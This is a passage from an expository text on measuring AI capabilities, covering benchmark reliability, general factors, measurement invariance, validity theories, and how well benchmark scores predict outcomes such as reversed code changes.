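Evaluators sometimes offer reliability as proof that a test measures something. Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated testing or similar sets of items. For a test of $n$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, a standard estimate is

$$\frac{n\bar{r}}{1+(n-1)\bar{r}}$$

With 400 items and an average correlation of just 0.05 between items, the reliability estimate is 20/20.95, or about 0.95, which most testers would call excellent. The estimate is high mainly because the test is long, so the items need to have only a little in common. What they have in common could be that they require reasoning, but it could also be that they require putting an answer in the required box.

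A large first factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability either. If ten small models score around 40 on every test and ten large ones score around 80, with only noise separating the models within each group, all the tests will correlate strongly. One factor will then account for nearly all the variation, whether the tests cover algebra, spelling or French history. That factor separates large models from small ones, but it doesn't show whether large models have one broad ability or many separate ones that improve together as models grow.

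### The general factor in language models

Researchers have found such a factor repeatedly. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who started with 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. A general factor, together with a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, fit the scores acceptably. Categories taken from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, did not. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Model size explained a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

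Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size, and analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 tasks, ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then corrected the scores for guessing, converted them to logits, and let the factors depend on the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values). This analysis instead produced two factors of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

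The figures don't support this. When Kearns used logits without any information about size, the leading factors had 41% and 37%, so the change of scale alone had produced almost all of the split. Directly removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a good deal in common. Parameter count also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis much less accurately than the factors did. Kearns's factors had a smaller average error than an existing method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

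Even a perfect correlation with model size would not settle what the factor is, because size may be one of the causes of a real ability. Vocabulary tests, for example, measure word knowledge even though older children score higher. Kearns does not claim to have shown causation and suggests experiments on the models' internals as a next step.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, interpret the general factor differently. They used individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard's six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. They prefer a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, and they regard it as real because it persisted when they drew different sets of items.

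Under their model, two systems can have equal scores on every benchmark in a leaderboard and still have different underlying abilities. Suppose that half the items on each benchmark have a discrimination of 1.5 for the general factor and 0.5 for the specific one, that the other half have the reverse, and that all have a difficulty of 0. System X has a general ability of 1 and specific abilities of 0. System Y has a general ability of 0 and specific abilities of 1. Each has an 82% chance of answering correctly on one half of the items and a 62% chance on the other, so both should score 72% on every benchmark. On a new test that depends only on the general factor, with a discrimination of 1, X should score 73% and Y 50%. This difference could not have been predicted from the benchmark totals, although it could have been from the pattern of answers to individual items.

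The choice matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, type of training and submitter, about 90% of the original top 10% stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Under all six structures the researchers tested, some items remained more closely related than the factors could explain. The more flexible structures fitted well even after the researchers shuffled the items randomly among the benchmarks. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that "reasoning" or "knowledge" is the right name for what a group of items shares.

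### Whether benchmarks separate the abilities they name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested more directly whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its authors said it measured. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared the model rankings on the other 48. If the labels are right, rankings should agree more closely between benchmarks with the same label than between benchmarks with different labels.

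For capabilities, this often failed. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. The researchers also fitted item response models to pairs of benchmarks, assuming either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the gain was 0.062 for benchmarks of refusing harmful requests paired with benchmarks of refusing harmless ones.

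The way a benchmark scores answers also mattered. When Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared answer format together to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, shared format had about twice the effect of shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to whether another language model judged the answers, the effect of concept disappeared. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, as one would expect from the gym item. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

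The benchmarks' failure to separate reasoning from knowledge may mean that they are poor, or that a strong general factor is hiding a real difference between the two abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before making their comparison. They also warn that weak agreement among safety benchmarks is not necessarily a flaw, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

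### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the ability in the same way in every group compared. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition, due to the psychometrician William Meredith, as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of test answers, $\xi$ is the ability and $g$ is the group. Once the ability is known, the group adds no information about the answers. Groups may still differ in their average scores, provided that they differ in ability. A weaker version requires only the loadings to match.

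When researchers give human tests to language models, the groups being compared are people and models. Sühr and colleagues argue against interpreting the results as human traits before checking invariance, because psychologists choose and calibrate the items using human answers. Their example is a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with "is talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "is quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the first item and, after reversal, 2 on the second. Its average is 3, which is close to the human average, although its answers contradict each other. Comparing average scores would miss this contradiction, but comparing the loadings would show that the items no longer measure the same trait.

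Invariance can also fail between versions of one benchmark. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted a separate item response model for each language. Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages reached 0.54 for the difficulty of the mathematics problems, but only about 0.18 for discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. An item that discriminates well in English may therefore do so poorly in Telugu.

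To find out which items had changed, the researchers put each language on a common scale with English, using the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors. Among the remaining items, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. The average shift across all the items tested was about 22 percentage points in the probability of a correct answer.

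Rankings were less affected. Dhar and colleagues used difficulty estimates from one language to select half of the items, then ranked models in another language on those items. For models not used in the selection, the correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was typically 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. A shift that affects all models alike changes their scores but not their order. English results might therefore be enough to choose the best of several models for use in Swahili, but anyone who wants to know whether a model's mathematical ability is lower in Swahili would first have to deal with the items that changed.

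### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the engineer's evidence has to establish. Kane's view, introduced in the previous section, is that validity belongs to an interpretation. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares that view, which goes back to Samuel Messick, with a causal account by Denny Borsboom and colleagues and an older account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea of a nomological network, which is a set of stated relations among abilities and observable results.

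| Account | What makes A's score a measure of programming ability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom and colleagues) | The ability exists, and variation in it causes variation in scores | Researchers have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition |
| Interpretation (Messick, Kane) | Evidence supports the meaning and use that people give the score | It offers little help in saying what the ability is |
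| Network (Cronbach and Meehl, Freiesleben) | Scores relate to other measures as a theory of the ability predicts | The relations may hold for some other reason |

Freiesleben argues that the causal account is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. People would also lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do if they refused to speak of capabilities until someone found the mechanism. The interpretation account avoids this difficulty, but it assumes that people already know what they mean by "reasoning".

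Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to draw up the network before they build the benchmark. They would list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. For example, it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether the predicted correlations appear. This is easier with language models than with people, since researchers can run any number of tests on a model.

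If a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the theory could be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is sensible given the state of benchmark design, but researchers who always blame the benchmark can never find out that the theory is wrong. The network also provides little evidence unless it rules some results out. Nearly all capability benchmarks correlate positively, so predicting one more positive correlation is a weak test. Predicting that reasoning benchmarks will correlate more strongly with each other than with knowledge benchmarks is a much stronger test, and that prediction failed in the study by Desai and colleagues.

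Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben accepts that they don't establish a cause, but treats agreement with the network as a necessary condition and partial justification for using words such as "reasoning". A correlation between two abilities across 53 models describes how those models differ from one another. It doesn't show that the abilities depend on each other within any one model, or that training a model on one will improve the other.

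The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Kane also thinks that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Of the three standards, a network is the most demanding one that evaluators can apply now with benchmark scores alone. Causal knowledge would be more useful to the engineer, because it would help show when a relation between scores is likely to stop holding.

### Human ability categories applied to machines

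Freiesleben suggests Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a widely used account of human cognitive abilities, as a starting point for a network. The theory grew out of decades of factor analysis of people's test scores. It arranges abilities in three levels, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and a general factor at the top.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human abilities to score AI systems in ten domains worth 10 points each. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57.

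| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Taking the domains from an existing theory prevents anyone from dropping those where a favoured system does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with this advantage. The paper also distinguishes the theory, which predates the dispute about AGI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. The evidence for CHC in humans does not justify those decisions.

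It also doesn't show that the ten domains are separate abilities in machines. Researchers separated the domains in people because tests within a domain correlated more closely than tests from different domains. The same pattern would have to appear across a large and varied pool of AI systems, with similar loadings. Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar pattern and did not find it, though their tests came from a leaderboard and were not designed for this purpose. Kearns thinks it is misguided to apply an entire human theory to machines. Freiesleben considers it a reasonable place to start, partly because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but thinks the network for language models may turn out to be different.

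The processes may differ as well. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a system can compensate for a lack of long-term storage by keeping a very long text in its context window, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide real weaknesses. That is plausible for tasks that build on weeks of experience. But people also rely on notes and reference books, so whether to say that such a system lacks memory or has a different kind of memory depends partly on what we want to predict.

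On present evidence, the profile shows how well a system can do tasks chosen to represent human abilities. It supports the narrow claim that GPT-5 failed tasks that require retaining new information. Nobody has yet supplied the evidence of invariance needed to interpret "4 out of 10" as the amount of working memory GPT-5 has, in the sense that a person has working memory.

The total also depends on how much a point in each domain counts. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, ten come from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not take in images or sound. A point for hearing equals a point for mathematics only because the researchers gave every domain the same weight. They call equal weighting one of many possible choices and warn that the total could mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would in effect have amnesia.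 *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under different rules for combining the domains. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, which avoids having to choose a rule for combining the domain scores but does not give the domains a common unit. Full marks in every domain stand for the proficiency of a well-educated adult, but partial marks depend on which tasks the researchers included and how many points each one carries. GPT-5 scores 4 points in both working memory and visual processing, but it may not be equally far from human performance in the two domains.

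## Predicting a specified outcome

The manager who wants the company to undo no more than one in ten of system A's changes next quarter needs an accurate forecast and doesn't need the engineer's evidence about programming ability. Anyone can check the forecast by counting, provided that people agreed beforehand on what to count.

### Delimiting the outcome

A bounded outcome is a result that someone has delimited in advance by system, cases, conditions, measure and period, the same five things that Reynolds records for the target of a projection. The manager's version might look like this:

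| Part | What the manager writes down |
|---|---|
| System | The current build of A in the company's harness, with settings frozen on 1 January and an engineer's review before merging |
| Cases | Every change A writes that an engineer merges into the main code |
| Conditions | The company's live code and existing test suite |
| Measure | The share of those changes that an engineer reverses within 30 days |
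| Period | Changes merged from 1 January to 31 March |

The 30-day limit gives every change the same amount of time to fail. Without it, a change merged on 31 March would have little time to fail before the quarter ended. The manager should also decide in advance whether a change counts as reversed when an engineer quietly rewrites it. Someone who decides this after seeing the results can often find a definition that makes the forecast correct.

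In psychology, the criterion is the external result that a score is meant to predict, and predictive validity is how well the score predicts it. The share of reversed changes can serve as a criterion because it can be counted, unlike "trustworthy coding".

### Floors and ceilings

A percentage is also bounded mathematically, since it can't go below 0 or above 100. This is independent of whether the outcome has been delimited in advance. Accuracy has a limited range, for example, but it isn't delimited until someone names the cases. A company can delimit next quarter's revenue in advance even though revenue has no upper limit.

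A limited range makes prediction harder because equal gains in ability stop producing equal gains in the outcome. In the item response model with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a system of ability $\theta$ passes with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$:

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

One unit of ability adds 23 percentage points to the pass rate in the middle of the scale but only three near the top. The gain is also small near the bottom, where abilities of −4 and −3 give pass rates of 2% and 5%.

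Systems near a limit are therefore harder to tell apart. On a test of 400 items, the expected score gap between systems with abilities of 0 and 1 is about seven times its standard error, but the gap between abilities of 3 and 4 is only a little over twice its standard error. When systems score near a benchmark's ceiling, their scores vary little and so provide little basis for prediction, even if the systems differ a good deal on other tasks.

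Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared the published scores of 34 models on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The top five models on SWE-bench had scores that spanned only 1.3 points on that test but 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Amin's fitted line, which predicts a GPQA score as 0.513 times the SWE-bench score plus 46.4, would predict a gap of only 0.7 points on GPQA. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, the line predicts 87.9 on GPQA Diamond, and the actual score was 91.3. The 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points either way, so it extends to an impossible 104%. Fitting the line to the logits of the scores would have kept the interval below 100%.

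Small differences near a ceiling can matter a great deal. Going from 95% to 98% removes about 60% of the remaining failures, whereas going from 50% to 73% removes 46%. A two-point overestimate is minor in a forecast of 50%, but in a forecast of 98% it means twice as many failures as expected.

### Predicting without measuring

A score can predict an outcome well without measuring the ability that produces it. Suppose each past system's reading skill equals its arithmetic skill, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and an analyst averages the two into one score. The analyst wants to predict the result of a reading task, which equals the system's reading skill.

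| System | Arithmetic | Reading | Mean score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past system 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Past system 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Past system 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| New system | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The mean predicts the outcome perfectly for the past systems, although half of it comes from arithmetic, which the task does not involve. For the new system, it predicts 6, but the actual outcome is 3.

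A company that bought only systems of the old kind could have relied on the mean indefinitely. But the mean was never a sound measure of reading, because improving a system's arithmetic alone would have raised it. No amount of data from the old systems could have revealed this flaw, even if some of those systems had been held out for testing.

Correlations among real benchmarks may have weakened in a similar way. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation) accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when systems trained to reason at length began to appear.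 The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the earlier group to 0.43 in the later one.

The later group contains only four models, so Krakauer treats the finding as preliminary. Ceiling effects may also have contributed, because the best models' scores were by then clustered near the top of several of these tests. But if the change is real, the average of the four benchmarks became a less reliable predictor of a model's score on any one of them, as in the reading example.

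### Measuring without predicting

Now suppose that arithmetic and reading are unrelated. Four systems have arithmetic skills of 3, 3, 9 and 9 and reading skills of 3, 9, 3 and 9, and the analyst has a test that measures arithmetic perfectly. The two systems that are weak at arithmetic average 6 on the reading task, and so do the two that are strong. The arithmetic score is therefore useless for predicting reading, even though the test is accurate. The best forecast from it is 6 for every system, which is wrong by three points each time.

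A sound measure of a relevant ability can also fail to predict an outcome. If every system on a company's shortlist reads well enough to do the task without a mistake, a reading test won't predict any failures, because they will come from something else, such as a server that times out.

Improving a benchmark as a measure therefore need not improve its predictions. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this with four popular benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and a revised version of each, in which researchers had removed or reworded faulty items. They ran 23 models on both versions and on eight other tasks, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. For most pairs, they found no reliable difference in how well the two versions predicted the other tasks. The clearest difference was for WinoGrande, which tests whether models can resolve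 ambiguous pronouns and other references. The original had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task about false beliefs, compared with 0.35 for the reworded version, which Gevers and Daelemans had helped to make.

Reynolds cites a more troubling case, in which Jana Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to assess human attitudes. The results were moderately reliable and correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts; for example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behaviour in matching tasks, the rankings disagreed with those from the questionnaires. For sexism and racism, models with higher questionnaire scores tended to show less of the bias in their behaviour. An attitude test with this pattern is probably not a sound measure of attitudes, so the case is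 not a clean example of a sound measure that fails to predict. It does show that reliability and the expected internal correlations are no substitute for checking scores against the outcome.

### One factor, but better predictions from several

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied a test of measurement and a test of prediction to the same scores and got different results. Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, add anything to a general index of capability. Companies use rankings on these benchmarks to decide what to buy.

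The data came from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests all models in the same harness. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu used. Four are economic: GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which the model serves a simulated user. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds only 59 minutes before capturing the data.

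In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variation that the benchmarks share), far above the preset threshold of 50%. To decide how many factors to count, Zhu used each factor's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for in units of one benchmark. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from random data of the same size. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor met this criterion when Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, too. Under the preset rule, the economic benchmarks therefore form no factor of their own. They group together in the three-factor solution, but no criterion supported extracting three factors,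 and Zhu treats that result as exploratory.

The first factor tracked release date closely. Removing the effect of date lowered its share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. This was just short of the preset threshold of 15, so Zhu reported a failure. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, too wide to determine whether the true drop reached the threshold.

For the predictive test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. The configurations were split into five groups. Zhu estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four groups, predicted the fifth, and rotated until every group had been held out. The measure of success is

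$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, predicting the average for everyone gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the benchmark being predicted.

| Predictor | Typical error | $R^2$ |
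|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Predictions from three factors had a lower squared error than predictions from the mean, by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The error was lower for all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. It was also lower for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the advantage isn't specific to economic ones.

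Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different thresholds. One test detects a second factor only if it accounts for more variance than chance would produce among 96 configurations, which is a large amount. A forecast can improve by using much smaller regularities. Leaderboards should therefore keep reporting separate benchmarks, because a single index captures most of the differences between models but discards some useful information.

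However, the gain doesn't necessarily come from additional abilities. The mean weights all eleven benchmarks equally. Even if a single ability lay behind every score, the best forecast would give more weight to the less noisy benchmarks, and a formula with three factors can do that. Comparing three factors with one well-estimated factor would be a natural check, but the first factor alone predicted almost nothing, which is strange for a factor that accounts for most of the variation the benchmarks share. Zhu notes that the data determine its direction only weakly.

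The result also depends on the type of formula. The figures above come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same improvement. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18 in squared error. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge, and they may need more than 96 configurations. But the plan hadn't specified a method, so the finding should be claimed only for linear predictors.

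Zhu lists other limits. The study describes one leaderboard on one date. Release date is a proxy for everything that differs between older and newer models, including real progress. When one economic benchmark was held out, the other three remained among the predictors, and Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four. Most importantly for a buyer, the predicted outcome was always another benchmark score, so the $R^2$ of 0.808 for GDPval and its companion benchmarks does not show how well anything predicts the quality of work in an office.

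In the first row of the table, release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance in economic scores without any test results. Release date predicts these scores, even though it isn't an ability, because newer models tend to be better. It will stop predicting them if that stops being true.

### Matching the test to the target

An out-of-sample test is informative only if the held-back cases resemble the cases the predictor will be used on. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose small sets of benchmarks from which to predict a model's other scores. On one collection of models, it chose the benchmarks using older models and tested the predictions on newer ones, then repeated the process with random splits of the same sizes. For one selection method, $R^2$ was about the same on the newer models as on the random splits. But newer models can differ from older ones as a group, which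 affects $R^2$. When the study removed this effect by measuring against the newer models' own average, $R^2$ was 0.311 lower than on the random splits. The other methods lost similar amounts. Testing only on random splits would therefore have greatly overstated how well the predictions could tell new models apart.

### Beating a simple baseline

A small average error doesn't always mean a forecast is useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that benchmarks with widely spread scores were harder to predict than those on which models scored similarly. If every system scores between 97% and 99%, a forecast of 98% for all of them is never off by more than a point, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Predictions therefore have to be compared with those of a simple rule. For the manager, a natural rule is that next quarter's rate of reversed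 changes will equal last quarter's. If that rule does as well as a forecast based on benchmarks, the benchmarks haven't improved the prediction.

Gevers and Daelemans used a more demanding baseline, a predictor given only model size and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense. They fitted it to five of their six model families and tested it on the sixth, then did the same with commonsense scores added. Adding those scores raised $R^2$ from −0.28 to 0.48 for the false-belief task, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for a task about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For recognising sarcasm and another task about speakers' attitudes, every version of the predictor did worse than predicting the average.

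The baseline for false beliefs was worse than the average, so the gain of 0.77 overstates how useful the commonsense scores are. Measured against the average, their gain was 0.48, which is still respectable. Prediction failed on the task about speakers' attitudes, but that task had only 31 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. Much of the difference between models could be luck, which no predictor can anticipate.

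Matching benchmarks to tasks by label didn't improve prediction. Across the whole study, pairs from the same domain, such as a social reasoning benchmark and a social task, were less closely correlated than pairs from different domains. The commonsense benchmarks also didn't reliably identify the best models. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

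### Calibrated intervals

A forecast that engineers will reverse 8% of changes is of limited use to the manager without a range. A method's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the actual outcome about 90% of the time.

One way to construct such intervals is to make forecasts for many cases whose results are already known and sort the errors by size. If 90% of the errors are smaller than 13 points, the next forecast gets a margin of 13 points each way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos refine this for BenchPress, their method of filling in missing benchmark scores, by widening the margin for forecasts that seem riskier. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, but its 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, because they have to cover all but the largest tenth of the errors. The median alone doesn't show how far off some of the forecasts were.

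A separate experiment varied how many models already had a known score on the benchmark being predicted. The 80% intervals contained the true score almost exactly 80% of the time throughout, and their median width shrank from 32 points with five known scores to 23 with twenty. The intervals were therefore wide enough to reflect the greater uncertainty when few scores were known.

The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. In the reading and arithmetic example, every past error was zero, so the method would have given the new system an interval of zero width around 6, but the result was 3.

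Calibration also doesn't make a forecast informative. Suppose 8% of A's changes fail. A forecaster who gives every change an 8% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help an engineer who has time to check only some of them decide which to check. Another forecaster gives four-fifths of the changes a 2% chance and the rest a 32% chance. The average is still 8%, but if those figures are right, the engineer knows which fifth to check. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the consequences of failure and the effort needed to prevent it, which these forecasts don't estimate.

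### What counts as one observation

The Ontario law firm's imagined study covered 400 requests. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the developer's benchmark score predicts which memos will be defective. Someone adds a column for the score to the firm's records and enters 90 in every row, because all the memos came from the same system. The slope of a regression of defects $y$ on scores $x$ is

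$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{0}{0}$$

since every $x_i$ equals the average. A number that is the same for all 400 requests can't distinguish the ones that fail from the ones that don't. Reynolds describes the mistake as manufacturing a sample size by repeating a constant.

To predict which requests fail, the firm needs something that differs between requests, such as how many authorities the search returned, how old they are, or whether appeal courts have disagreed about them. The type of request would also work, since nearly all the defects under ordinary search were in memos about notice of dismissal.

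If the claim is that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defects, each system counts as one observation. Suppose the firm tries a second product on the same kinds of request. The higher-scoring product has defects in 6% of 400 memos and the lower-scoring one in 12% of another 400. The difference is about three standard errors, which is good evidence that the higher-scoring product is better at this work. But it is almost no evidence that benchmark scores predict defects, because if scores and defects were unrelated, the higher-scoring product would still have fewer defects half the time. Testing the same two products on another thousand requests wouldn't change that. With five products, unrelated scores would have a one in 120 chance of putting them all in the right order.

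The same arithmetic applies to a study of whether occupation-specific benchmarks predict success at professional work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Alexander Wan and colleagues generated a benchmark for each of 43 occupations and compared the results with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, and the new benchmarks matched or beat generic ones in most comparisons. According to Zhu, the correlations were calculated across ten models. For a single correlation of 0.67 among ten models, a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over occupations narrows this interval less than it would if each occupation were tested on different models.

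Even separate rows for separate systems may not be independent. Some of Zhu's 96 configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Zhu therefore repeated the predictive test with one row for each of 89 base models, and the advantage of three factors was practically unchanged at 0.038. Gevers and Daelemans went further by holding out whole families, since the scores of a model's close relatives can help considerably in predicting its own. Their 23 models allowed only six such tests, so they call the results descriptive.

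## From tested tasks to new tasks

The manager at the software company has A's score on 400 short problems and wants a forecast for a large, old and poorly documented codebase. Researchers have tested forecasts for fresh questions of the same sort, for other benchmarks, which differ more from the original questions, and for professional work, which usually differs most. Forecasts tend to get worse as the difference grows, though unevenly, and in a few studies the systems with better scores did worse on the new task.

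### Fresh items of the same kind

Models scored lower on the ImageNet test set that Benjamin Recht's team rebuilt in 2019 than on the original, but their ranking hardly changed. When the team instead chose the new pictures that its human labellers had recognised most reliably, the models scored slightly higher than on the original test. Absolute scores therefore depended heavily on how easy the pictures were to recognise.

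The item response model shows how scores can fall while the order survives. Suppose three systems have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, every item has a discrimination of 1, and the new items are one unit harder than the old ones:

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items (difficulty 0) | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| New items (difficulty 1) | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Every system scores lower, but their ranking stays the same. The best system loses 15 points and the others lose 23. Similarly, the more accurate ImageNet models lost less than the others.

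As with the translated tests, the systems keep the same order because the extra difficulty is the same for all of them. But the new pictures might also be blurry, and the blur might make them another 1.5 units harder for the best system and no harder for the other two. The best system's success rate would then be 38%, and it would drop to second place. Without such an uneven change, a company could use the benchmark to choose between systems, even if the scores were much higher than the systems' success rates on the new pictures.

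Exposure to test items is more damaging because systems often differ in how much of a test they have seen. Let $p$ be the chance that a system solves an item it has never seen, and $m$ the share of test items whose answers it has memorised. Then

$$\text{expected score} = m + (1-m)p$$

A system that solves 50% of unseen items and has memorised 30% of the test should score 65%, which is higher than the 60% expected from a stronger system that solves 60% of unseen items and has memorised nothing. If both had memorised 30%, the weaker system would score 65% and the stronger one 72%, so the ranking would be correct but the gap would be 7 points instead of 10.

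SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example of a benchmark that became unreliable. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects, whose code and eventual fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It had also audited problems that models often failed and found that well over half had tests that rejected correct solutions.

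The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they do not cancel out. Some faulty tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail. So near the top of the scale, no one could tell from a higher score alone whether a model programs better or has seen more of the original fixes.

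### The 18-scale method

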